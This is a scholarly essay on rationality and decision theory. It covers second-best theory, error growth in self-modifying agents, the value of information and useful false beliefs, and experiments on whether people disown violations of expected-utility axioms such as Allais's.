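When people can't fully reach an ideal, moving one step closer to it can make things worse. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster explained why in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). They proved that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of the several conditions for an ideal economy, it is generally no longer best to meet the others. An economy that meets more of the conditions may therefore be worse than one that meets fewer. For example, a monopoly that pollutes charges too much and sells too little. Breaking it up would lower prices, but it would also increase output and therefore pollution.

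The same can happen when two of a person's faults offset each other. Suppose someone considers business projects that gain $100 if they succeed and lose $100 if they fail. They should accept any project with at least a 50% chance of success. But they overestimate every chance by 20 percentage points, and they are also so afraid of failure that they insist on a chance of at least 70%. The result is that they accept exactly the right projects. If the true chances are evenly spread from 0% to 100%, their average gain is $25 for each project they consider:

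| Faults | Projects they accept | Average gain per project considered |
|---|---|---|
| Both | True chance of at least 50% | $25 |
| Fear only | True chance of at least 70% | $21 |
| Overconfidence only | True chance of at least 30% | $21 |
| Neither | True chance of at least 50% | $25 |

Curing either fault alone costs them $4 a project.

Foresight can make an impatient person worse off. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) describes someone who can see one film in the next four weeks. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in successive weeks, but the person is present-biased and counts anything after the current week at half its worth. If they don't foresee their own impatience, they plan to wait for the last film but give in during the third week, when 8 now seems better than half of 13. If they do foresee it, they know they would give in during the third week, so in the second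 week they would compare 5 with half of 8, and go. So in the first week they compare 3 with half of 5, and go to the worst film. An ideal agent has both patience and foresight, but gaining only foresight reduces what this person gets from 8 to 3.

The theorem of second best is a problem for Omohundro's picture of an agent that becomes more rational by removing its weaknesses as it finds them, because each repair may be worth making only if the agent also makes another. However, the theorem doesn't show that partial improvement usually fails, or justify leaving every fault alone. Whether a particular repair will help depends on how it interacts with the faults that remain.

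The philosopher Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that it can be worth getting closer to an ideal of rationality that we can't reach. Her main example is coherence, which requires people's degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sold them both would make 20 cents whatever the weather. We can also measure how inaccurate the beliefs are by taking the distance of each from the truth, counting a truth as 1 and a falsehood as 0, then squaring the distances and adding them up:

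| Confidence in rain | Confidence in no rain | Sure loss | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20 cents | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 55% | 55% | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 50% | 50% | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 20% | 10 cents | 0.05 | 1.45 |

Moving from the first row to either the second or the last halves the sure loss. The move to the second row makes the beliefs more accurate whether or not the day stays dry, but the move to the last makes them much less accurate if it does. Glauber De Bona and Staffel generalised this in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) and *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (2018). With suitable measures, some ways of becoming less incoherent are sure to make a person's beliefs more accurate, but others are not.

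So partial progress towards an ideal can help if the person takes the right route. In the example, that means changing both beliefs together, which someone who can change only one belief at a time might not be able to do. The result also concerns the accuracy of beliefs, but the person who foresaw their own impatience had perfectly accurate beliefs and still saw the worst film.

### Small errors that grow

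An agent that can rewrite itself might turn a small error into a large one. Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification does not harm an agent that always chooses optimally and judges the future by its present goals. Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak, in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model but let the agent make mistakes.

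As before, γ is the agent's discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is the highest total it can score. Suppose that, judged from the first step, its choice is worse than the best one by at most a small amount ε. Now let δ be the amount that it loses from step t onwards, on average, because of the changes it has made to itself. From the first step, this loss looks smaller, because the agent discounts it t − 1 times. The discounted loss, γ^(t−1) × δ, can't be more than ε. So δ can't be more than ε/γ^(t−1), and it can't be more than the whole of the agent's possible score either. The worst-case loss from step t is therefore

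min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the limit starts very low and rises to the maximum possible score of 10:

| Step | Greatest possible loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 5.0 |
| 67 and later | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. With these numbers, it performs perfectly for 66 steps, passing control each time to a slightly different successor, and does nothing useful from step 67 on. It then loses all the value still available, but discounted to the first step, that loss is only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted error.

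Whether this is a disaster depends on why the agent discounts the future. If it really cares so little about what happens after step 66, it has lost almost nothing by its own standards. If it discounts only because distant events are hard to calculate, or if its later self has interests of its own, the loss is real. The limit also grows more slowly when the agent is more patient. With γ at 0.99, the limit is still below 0.02 at step 50 and doesn't reach its maximum, now 100, until step 918.

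Tětek and colleagues find that other kinds of error don't grow in this way. They consider agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discount factors. Such an agent approves only changes that look harmless by its own lights, so it keeps its original error without adding to it. That doesn't make the error small:

| Error | Limit on the loss, at any step |
|---|---|
| Scores each step wrongly by up to 0.01 | 0.2 out of 10 |
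| Misjudges the chances of its next observation by up to one percentage point | about 1.7 out of 10 |
| Uses a discount factor of 0.9 when 0.95 is correct | about 8.5 out of 20 |

An agent that is consistently too impatient may therefore lose more over its first fifty steps than one whose errors grow. None of these limits cover people's present bias, because the model assumes that agents discount exponentially.

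A worst-case limit shows how bad things could get, but not how likely that is. The loss reaches the limit only if every error does as much damage as possible, and ordinary errors might partly cancel out. The limit is also an average over what the agent might observe, so the loss can be larger after an unlucky observation. Nobody in the model corrects the agent, whereas people change slowly and their friends may notice the change.

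The contrast with agents that don't modify themselves also depends on Tětek and colleagues' assumption that such an agent stays within ε of the best choice at every step. But an agent could follow a fixed rule such as "work for 66 steps, then stop" without ever modifying itself. An agent's protection comes from making choices that are still nearly optimal when it judges them afresh at each later step, so a self-modifying agent that did this would also be safe. That would give people a reason to review a changed habit from time to time instead of trusting the judgement that led to it.

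### Free information and useful false beliefs

An ideal agent never has a reason to avoid free information. The statistician I. J. Good (1967) proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. In symbols,

E[ max EU(a | e) ] ≥ max EU(a),

where a is the action and e is what the agent learns. On the left, the agent learns e and then picks the best action. On the right, it has to pick one action without knowing e. The left side can't be lower, because the agent could always ignore what it learned and do what it would have done anyway.

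The airport driver, who knows that the bridge is faster on 70% of days, will take it unless they learn something more. If a free traffic report is correct 80% of the time, they should follow it, and they will be right 80% of the time. If the report is correct only 60% of the time, they should ignore it and take the bridge, and they will still be right 70% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, draws the right conclusions and gives up nothing to learn. It also assumes that knowledge affects the agent only by improving its choices. Without these conditions, ignorance can be better. In the staged version of the Allais choice, Buchak's cautious chooser did worse by their own standards if they learned that they had a low ticket and then gambled, so they would have a reason not to look at it.

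The most important exception for ordinary people may be motivation. Nate Soares argues in *Dark Arts of Rationality* that people should sometimes deliberately adopt false beliefs or new goals, because they can't directly control how motivated they are. An aspiring rock star wants fame and money, and practises the sitar only as a means to them. She cuts corners and writes dull songs. If she came to love music for its own sake, she would play in every spare hour and have a better chance of becoming famous, so changing her goals would help her achieve the ones she has now.

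Soares's idea resembles the behaviour of idealised agents that adopt new goals to serve their old ones, but he uses "goal" in a more modest sense, to mean an activity that feels worthwhile in itself rather than one of a person's considered values. A musician can learn to love practising without giving up any of those values.

False beliefs are harder to defend. Soares describes telling himself, while studying, that his willpower never runs out, although he believed that it did. He kept the belief in a mental "compartment", acting on it when it helped and checking it against his real beliefs. It may have been closer to the truth than he thought, since a 23-laboratory replication published by Martin Hagger and colleagues in 2016 found almost no sign that using willpower depletes it. Soares also got himself to feel that dangerous artificial intelligence would arrive within about fifteen years,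 though his considered estimate was much less certain. He found this a strong motivator but didn't recommend it, warning that it could cause guilt and intense stress.

Yudkowsky argued in 2007, in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*, that nobody can rationally choose to be biased. To choose well, you would need an accurate idea of how much the bias will harm you, and would then have to forget what you knew and forget that you had forgotten it. His example is a driver who is happily overconfident and doesn't wear a seat belt. The driver can't tell whether the happiness is worth the danger without knowing how well they drive, and once they know that, they can no longer be overconfident.

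The argument works well against the driver, but it seems too strong as a general rule. People can estimate how much harm a bias would do without knowing their own case exactly, just as they can buy insurance without knowing whether their house will burn down. They can also change their beliefs indirectly, by choosing what they read or whom they spend time with. Soares keeps the accurate belief alongside the useful one instead of trying to forget it. That avoids Yudkowsky's objection, though the useful belief may then be just a way of directing attention, not really a belief.

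A participant in *a dialogue on doublethink* gives a further reason for caution. People notice many of their mistakes only because they are trying to be accurate about everything, so they might lose much of the benefit by making even one deliberate exception. If that is right, a person who tolerates a few useful falsehoods is much less accurate than one who tolerates none. This claim about how minds work needs evidence, and so does Soares's position, which rests mainly on his own experience. He has since added a note disclaiming the essay and saying that people can get all the same benefits without deceiving themselves.

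### Rules for people who can't trust their judgement

People can also protect themselves from a known fault by adopting a rule, which doesn't require them to believe anything false. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people need some rules that an ideal agent would not. He thinks humans evolved to seize power while sincerely believing they were doing it for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. If so, a person's belief that seizing power is right is weak evidence that it is.

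Suppose that on 100 occasions a leader feels certain that breaking the law would benefit the group by 10 units. The leader is right on 20 of them, but on the other 80 the group would lose 10 units each time. If the leader always acted on the feeling, the group would end up 600 units worse off than if the leader never broke the law. An ideal agent could pick out the 20 good occasions and gain the group 200 units, so a rule against ever breaking the law would only deprive the group of that gain.

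The rule has to forbid breaking the law even when breaking it would help. An exception for cases of real benefit would defeat the rule's purpose, because the leader thinks the benefit is real on all 100 occasions. The leader can admit that the rule will sometimes lead to the wrong choice and still have good reason to follow it.

Yudkowsky applies this to the philosophers' question of whether to push one person in front of a train to save five. In the question, the push is certain to work and there is no other way to save them. He suggests that a human could answer that people are never in a position to be so certain, though he thinks this would be something of a dodge, since people are sometimes forced to make such choices. He wouldn't apply the same rule to artificial minds that estimated consequences accurately and had no tendency to be corrupted by power.

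A commenter on the essay points out that the philosopher R. M. Hare had written at length about how the thinking of ideal reasoners differs from that of ordinary people. Yudkowsky likewise regards his rules as a way of getting good results, not as right in themselves. He illustrates this with imaginary minds that have the opposite fault, overestimating the harm they do to others. They would need a rule to do what benefits themselves even when it seems to hurt everyone else. Without it, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up others' oxygen.

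Whether a rule is good for someone depends on which way they tend to err, and they have to find that out with the same unreliable judgement that causes their errors. Records of what happened to other people can help, because they don't depend on how a choice feels to the person making it. But someone who already gives too little weight to their own interests will make that fault worse if they adopt a rule against selfishness because most people need one.

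## Do people disown their violations when shown them?

Five views of human irrationality give people different advice about their violations, and they disagree on four questions that experiments can help to answer:

- Do people count their violations as mistakes once they understand them? If they do, they have the same reason to fix them as Savage had. If they don't, Allais may have been right that a sensible person can leave them alone.
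- Does inconsistency cost people anything in practice? If it costs little, even a real mistake may not be worth correcting.
- Can people bind their own later choices? Someone who doesn't trust their later self needs to, and so does a resolute chooser who wants to stay cautious without paying for it.
- Do people protect their values from change? An idealised agent would, and would therefore keep any violation that expressed something it valued.

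Savage and Allais both understood the argument about the 100 tickets, but only Savage changed his answer. Since the 1960s, researchers have presented similar arguments to executives, students and paid volunteers, but the results don't show very clearly whether most people respond like Savage or like Allais.

### Talking people round

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes the pioneering attempt to test this, which Kenneth MacCrimmon published in 1968. Business executives made a set of choices and read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory. MacCrimmon then discussed the principles with them for about half an hour and let them revise their choices. Most of the choices agreed with the principles either from the start or after the discussion. This appears to support Savage, but half an hour with an expert puts some pressure on people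 to agree with him, and later researchers worried that MacCrimmon had unintentionally swayed the executives.

Slovic and Tversky used written arguments instead. In their 1974 experiment, 29 people made Allais's choices for imaginary prizes, read an argument for the answer they hadn't given, and chose again. The most common response still violated independence. In a second experiment, people saw the arguments for both sides. Most people's answers to the Allais problem then agreed with independence, yet they rated the argument against it as more convincing, so it is hard to say which response was their considered view.

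In 2024 the economists Humphrey and Kruse published a larger test, with 147 people and modest real prizes. They used two choices like Allais's, in which tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever option a person took. Each person then read a short argument against what they had done and made both choices again:

| First choices | People | Argument they read | Switched to the side it defended |
|---|---|---|---|
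| Obeyed independence | 87 | Allais's | 31 (36%) |
| Violated independence | 60 | Savage's | 32 (53%) |

Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers, but Allais's had more readers, so the number of people violating independence rose only from 60 to 61.

The arguments changed which violations people made. At first, the Allais pair and the opposite inconsistent pair were about equally common. Afterwards, 50 people chose the Allais pair and only 11 chose the opposite one, which nobody had defended. Humphrey and Kruse concluded that Allais's argument was the more persuasive, since 31 people switched from consistent choices to his pair and only 16 switched from his pair to consistent choices. This comparison is tilted in Allais's favor, because 87 people could have switched to his pair and far fewer could have switched away from it. Of those who started with his pair, 17 kept it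 and 16 became consistent.

After reading only a short argument, 65 of the 147 people switched from obeying independence to violating it, or the reverse. Some may have wanted to please the experimenters, although Kruse found in a separate experiment that people who saw both arguments switched about as often as people who saw only one. Others probably had no firm view beforehand. If so, asking whether they "really" made a mistake assumes a settled preference they didn't have.

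### Slips and preferences

Humphrey and Kruse's subjects showed no Allais pattern until somebody argued for it. That fits Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko's finding that the pattern depends heavily on the size and spacing of the prizes. An experimenter has to find people who show the pattern, and rule out that they did so by mistake, before asking whether they disown it.

Random errors can produce a strong common ratio effect even in someone whose underlying preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility. Suppose such a person slightly prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, and makes more errors the closer two options are in value. Suppose also that they take the sure sum 80% of the time. Dividing both chances by four, to 25% and 20%, also divides the difference in expected utility by four. In a standard (logistic) model of error, this person then takes the safer option only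 59% of the time. They therefore switch from safe to risky, which is the common ratio pattern, with probability 0.80 × 0.41, or about 33%, and from risky to safe with probability 0.20 × 0.59, or about 12%.

This explanation works less well for Allais's own example, where the difference in expected utility is the same in both choices. Errors that depended only on this difference would produce the two inconsistent pairs of choices equally often.

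Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues tested both effects with a method that doesn't depend on a particular model of choice or error. In new experimental data, they found systematic preferences for both patterns that noise couldn't explain. So the Allais pattern is real, though fragile. That doesn't make it reasonable, since people can make the same mistake systematically, as they did with Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles.

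### Rules that choose for you

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people disagree with their own choices without an expert telling them they were wrong. They asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The same people then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Finally, they saw each case in which their choices had broken a rule they had accepted.

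Accepting a rule could affect a participant's pay. If someone accepted transitivity and chose lottery A over B and B over C, the rule might then select A over C for them, and A might determine their pay. If they had declined the rule, they would have chosen between A and C themselves. Since people generally like to make their own choices, accepting a rule is fairly good evidence that they approve of it.

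Two of the six rules were transitivity and independence. Dominance required people to take the lottery with the better chances of good prizes. Consistency required them to choose the same way whenever the same choice came up. Under branch independence, if two lotteries share a possible result, changing that result in both must not change the choice. Allais's choices break this rule directly, because tickets 12 to 100 give the result that the lotteries share.

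The remaining rule, independence of irrelevant alternatives, was that if you choose an option from a larger set, you should also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. In an example of a violation from *Persistence or decay of strategic asymmetric dominance in repeated dyadic games*, a restaurant customer who dislikes seafood prefers the pasta bake to the mushroom risotto, but switches to the risotto after hearing that there is also a seafood dish.

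Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns adding options to a menu, and it applies even where there is no risk, as in the restaurant. Despite its name, it has little to do with the independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries with a third lottery. Anyone who has a fixed ranking of the options and takes the highest one available will obey independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchak's cautious chooser does, and so would Allais, who thought a rational person must be able to rank options. Evidence that people want to obey this rule therefore doesn't count against him.

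People have good reason to break the axiom when the extra option carries information. The online essay *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* compares a £10 bet that 1 + 1 = 2 with a £30 bet that the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1. Most of us would take the £10 bet. But if the description of a third bet revealed that the smallest factor is 71, we should switch to the £30 one. Nielsen and Rehbeck's lotteries gave people no such reason to switch. In one example, a person chooses a 40% chance of $6 over a 20% chance of $10, but chooses the $10 lottery when a 20% chance of $7 is also on offer. The $7 lottery is clearly worse than the $10 one and gives the chooser no new information.

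### What people did with the conflicts

Between 82% and 90% of subjects accepted each of the six rules. To check that subjects weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered a reversed version of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Only about 10% accepted these. But subjects who had accepted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that could easily be chance.

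When people saw a conflict, they could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was:

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
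| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the few remaining cases, people changed both or created a new conflict.)

Overall, people who had accepted a rule and broken it were more than three times as likely to correct their lottery choices as to give up the rule. With the reversed rules, they were more likely to give up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as evidence that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, though they don't claim that all of them are.

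The overall figure of 47% depends heavily on which questions the researchers asked. Dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 conflicts, and the researchers picked lotteries that were likely to provoke violations. The rows for independence and branch independence matter most for the dispute between Savage and Allais. People corrected their lottery choices in only a third of the independence conflicts and left nearly half unresolved. The correction rate was higher for branch independence, but it is based on only 22 cases from a single question.

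People may leave conflicts unresolved because they are tired. Subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they met one for a given rule and 40% the last time. That increase might be due to chance, but the figure rose from 33% to 65% in another version of the experiment, which charged people $1 for declining a rule and so produced more conflicts.

A follow-up with 500 people online is less encouraging for Savage. It tested only independence, which 75% accepted, and a reversed version, which 25% accepted. People who had broken independence changed their lottery choices to fit it in 31% of cases and dropped the rule in 24%. For the reversed rule, the figures were 31% and 22%. Hardly anyone could have a good reason to want the reversed rule, so some of the people who changed their choices were probably just following whatever rule they were shown.

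Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave the online subjects a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Among people with below-average scores, 36% changed their lotteries and 17% dropped the rule. Among people with above-average scores, 27% changed their lotteries and 30% dropped the rule. If violating independence were a mistake that careful thought reveals, we would expect the opposite pattern, with high scorers more willing to correct it.

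### Failing to see a mistake

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, re-analysed the 2022 data axiom by axiom and ran a new experiment with 451 people on independence of irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the axioms, but found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of them, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They found no such evidence for independence, branch independence, dominance or consistency.

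Allais's view explains only some of these results. Transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives both require a stable ranking, and people seem to disown choices that no ranking could explain while standing by choices that conflict only with the way expected utility theory combines probabilities. Dominance doesn't fit this pattern. Allais accepted it, nobody in this debate defends violating it, and 90% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects wanted to follow it, yet they left about half of their dominance violations in place after seeing an explanation.

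The likeliest reason is that they didn't see the problem. Suppose lottery A offers a 90% chance of $20, a 5% chance of $3 and a 5% chance of $2. Lottery B offers an 85% chance of $20, a 5% chance of $18 and a 10% chance of $2. B can look better, because two of its three prizes are large. Splitting the chances into matching pieces shows that it isn't:

| Lottery | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
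| A | $20 | $20 | $3 | $2 |
| B | $20 | $18 | $2 | $2 |

In *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) taught people to recognise dominance by switching between the short and split forms of the same choice. The training reduced violations only slightly.

If people keep violating a rule that they want to follow and that has no serious critics, then sticking with a violation is weak evidence that someone has thought it over and approved of it. Bayle and colleagues suggest much the same explanation for their own results, that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding axioms, which include independence, even when someone points them out. People who persist in the Allais choices may therefore be rejecting Savage's argument or may not have followed it, and it is hard to tell which from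 these experiments.

### An experiment with the opposite result

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought Nielsen and Rehbeck's 2022 design favoured the axioms. Almost any sensible rule looks attractive next to one that reverses your preferences. The design also gave people no reason to want to break a rule, and revisions were studied only among people who had first accepted it. Benjamin and colleagues had similarly complained that the simplicity of an abstract rule can be seductive when nobody mentions the possible drawbacks of following it.

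So Herweg and colleagues dropped the reversed rules and called the real ones "choice assistants". They displayed the lotteries to show what each would pay on the same draw, so that people could see what they might regret. Everyone reviewed all their choices for each rule together, including choices that had caused no conflict. The rules were dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency that requires treating two lotteries alike if they offer the same chances of the same prizes.

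Acceptance fell without the reversed rules for comparison. Of the 237 people in the main experiment, 83% accepted dominance and 68% accepted transitivity, but only 54% accepted consistency and 40% accepted branch independence.

Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and correcting their choices, and intentional if the person ended up declining the rule and still breaking it. Of the 240 cases that fitted either definition, 167 (about 70%) were intentional. They could classify 107 of the 237 people in the same way. Of these, 26 (24%) never violated a rule, another 26 made only mistakes, and 55, a little over half, violated at least one rule on purpose and none by mistake. The other 130 people fitted no clear category, so the result doesn't mean that half of all people knowingly reject the axioms.

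Much of the disagreement with the 2022 experiment comes from whom the researchers count. When Herweg and colleagues left out everyone who had declined a rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule:

| Rule | Intentional, counting everyone | Intentional, counting only those who first accepted the rule |
|---|---|---|
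| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Neither way of counting is quite fair. If we leave out people who declined a rule, we leave out those most likely to break it on purpose. But if we include them, we treat declining a rule as rejecting it, and Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to choose it. Such a person might break the rule without noticing, change nothing at the end, and count as an intentional violator, because only people who change something count as having made a mistake. In more than two-thirds of the cases that Herweg and colleagues call intentional, the person's decision about the rule was the same at the end as at the start. Some of those people surely broke the rule on purpose, but others may just have clicked through.

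The display seems to matter less, except for dominance. Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, which doesn't show what both options would pay on the same draw and so doesn't remind people of possible regret. Nobody violated dominance, because listing the prizes in order made the better lottery obvious. For the other three rules, 71% to 87% of the clear violations were still intentional, so the reminder wasn't producing the result.

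Herweg and colleagues didn't separately test their other changes, which included leaving out the reversed rules, changing the wording and having people review all their choices under a rule together. They also didn't test the general form of independence, or independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule with the strongest evidence of mistakes. Their most relevant finding for Allais is about branch independence. Across all participants, 58 clear violations of this rule were intentional and only 6 were mistakes. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, nobody who broke the rule gave it up. Confusion alone is unlikely to explain so many intentional violations, since 60% of people had declined the rule before they saw any lotteries.

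Humphrey and Kruse reported further evidence in 2025. According to Herweg and colleagues, people again often kept their violations after reading arguments about their own choices. People seem more likely to side with Allais when they read arguments about particular choices, and with Savage when they read rules stated in general terms. This may be because a rule leaves out the details that made the violation attractive, or because an argument with two named sides makes violating the axiom seem respectable.

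### Breaking independence into small steps

If people keep their violations because independence is hard to understand, they should give them up when someone explains the axiom in smaller pieces. Benjamin and colleagues tested this with 596 students at Cornell University, who made imaginary investments that determined how much they could spend each year in retirement. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them repeated the whole procedure.

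Benjamin and colleagues replaced independence with six simpler conditions, each requiring the same answer to two versions of a choice. For example, one version could be a lottery in two stages and the other a single lottery with the same final chances. After answering both versions separately, the students saw their answers side by side and said whether it made sense to choose differently. They could then change either answer, both or neither.

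Among the students who came back, inconsistent answers fell from 22% of the possible cases at the start to 8% at the end of the second session, and circular preferences fell from 38% to 5%. The students revised inconsistent pairs 46% of the time but pairs that already agreed only 2% of the time, so they weren't changing their answers just because somebody asked.

Students violated one condition about as often at the end as at the start, in about 14% of possible cases. Under this condition, a choice between a safe and a risky investment should not depend on whether you reached it by turning down a safe option earlier. Benjamin and colleagues suspected that people compare their results with the safe option they gave up. Their model based on this idea predicted that people would take more risk after turning down the safe option, but about as many became more cautious as took more risk.

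These results support Savage more than most do, and they suggest that much of the apparent resistance to independence is difficulty with its complexity. But Benjamin and colleagues used only chances of 25% and 50%, so the students never faced anything like the 1% chance of getting nothing that makes Allais's first choice so uncomfortable. They also admit that some of their wording may have hinted at an error, since students read that they had chosen one way in one question "but" another way in the other.

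When the students changed an answer, 46% said they had made a mistake the first time, while 38% said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both explanations as support for the axioms, but only the first group were disowning an error. The second group seem to have formed a preference during the experiment, and different questions might have led them to a different one.

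If reconsidering brings people closer to their lasting preferences, the answers they settle on in one session should match those they settle on weeks later. The students' first answers matched across the two sessions 68% of the time, and their revised answers matched 72% of the time. The revised answers were more stable, but the improvement was small compared with the fall in inconsistency within a session.

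### How to settle it

A better experiment would have to distinguish between people who reject Savage's argument, people who don't understand it, and people who agree with whatever they read last. It should use prizes large enough to produce the Allais pattern, perhaps by paying only a few of the participants.

Everyone would read both Savage's argument and Allais's, in random order. Half would first see independence as a general rule, and half would see it applied only to their own tickets. Some people in each half would also see reversed rules, so that the researchers could measure the effect of each design choice they now disagree about. People would have to apply Savage's argument to a new set of tickets to show that they had understood it. They would also face a few disguised dominance problems, because someone who can't spot a dominated lottery after an explanation may not have grasped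 the argument about independence either. This matters for a fair test of Allais's claim, which was only about rational people.

People would then have to choose again, so their old answers would not stand by default. A month later they would face the same kind of choice with different prizes and no reminder of either argument.

If Savage was right, people who pass the test of understanding should move towards independence whichever argument they read last, and should still follow it a month later. If Allais was right, many of those who understand should keep his pair of choices, including a month later. If people instead side with the last argument they read and return to their original choices within the month, neither man was right about them. They would have no settled attitude to correct or defend, and anyone who wanted to become more consistent would first have to decide which preferences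 to adopt.

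## Does inconsistency cost people anything?

Someone who understands Savage's argument and still prefers Allais's choices might give them up if they were expensive enough. Omohundro's idealised agent becomes consistent because its inconsistencies waste resources. Money-pump arguments show how a trader could take money from an inconsistent person, but not how often this happens or how long anyone would let it continue.

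### Two bets in a casino

Preference reversals should be easy to exploit. To produce them, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely win | 35/36 chance of $4 | 1/36 chance of $1 | +$3.86 |
| Big prize | 11/36 chance of $16 | 25/36 chance of $1.50 | +$3.85 |

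Many people would rather play the bet with the likely win, but put a higher price on the bet with the big prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, so the $16 strongly affects the price. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets.

Suppose someone prefers the likely win to the big prize, but values the likely win at $3.80 and the big prize at $5. A trader sells them the big prize for $5, lets them swap it for the likely win, and buys that back for $3.80. They again have neither bet, and they have lost $1.20.

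In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973), Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where people might take more care, and found the same reversals among its customers. But as Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig point out in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Lichtenstein and Slovic never linked the number of reversals to the amount of money that people won, so they didn't show that the reversals left these customers poorer.

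Some people defend their reversals. In one interview transcript, a subject prefers bet B to bet A but values A at 550 points and B at 400. When the experimenter presses the subject to lower the price of A, the subject answers that this "wouldn't be right". The experimenter then proposes a "money pump game". At those prices, the subject would lose 150 points in each round of trades like the ones above.

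### Trading until the reversals fade

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu carried out such trades. According to Arkes and colleagues, preference reversals fell from 39 to 5 among subjects who went through at most two trades, and from 55 to 1 after three trades in a group with no limit on trading. At $1.20 a trade, learning to avoid reversals would cost $3.60.

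Other experimenters had similar results. *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) found that people remained more consistent even when nobody was trading against them, including in hypothetical choices. They did so by lowering the prices they put on lotteries, which suggests that the high prices were the mistake and their choices were a better guide to what they wanted.

But people may learn to avoid a particular loss without becoming consistent in general. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which people faced six pairs of bets for real money, with no trader to exploit them, and reversed their preferences as often at the end as at the beginning. In an experiment by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, in which people choose the big prize but put a higher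 price on the likely win. Braga and colleagues attribute this to a feature of their procedure. Still, someone who has lost money by overpricing big prizes could easily overcorrect and be just as inconsistent as before.

### The search for victims

Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature for people who had been turned into money pumps. They found 107 articles about circular preferences and exploitation, but none reported a person who repeatedly lost money this way. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies, only four tested whether the inconsistency cost people money. None of 200 publications on preferences that change when another option is added showed a cost.

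They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of inconsistency making people poorer, sicker or less accurate. The replies mentioned ten studies, only one of which they thought worth a closer look. In that study, people bet more money on two events both happening than on one of those events happening, though the bets were hypothetical.

These searches reveal more about what researchers have studied than about what inconsistency costs. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers may have thought the cost too obvious to test, and that those who found no cost may have had trouble publishing. In the four studies that tested for a cost, inconsistent people could lose money, but in three of them most people stopped reversing their preferences after a few rounds. In the fourth, reversals were rare from the start and did not become rarer, but the average loss from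 each one fell by 39%.

Arkes and colleagues also argue that consistency is a poor guide to whether someone's beliefs are good. A person who gives a 99% chance that HIV doesn't cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does is consistent. They cite an estimate that a similar belief in the South African government under Thabo Mbeki led to about 330,000 deaths by delaying treatment.

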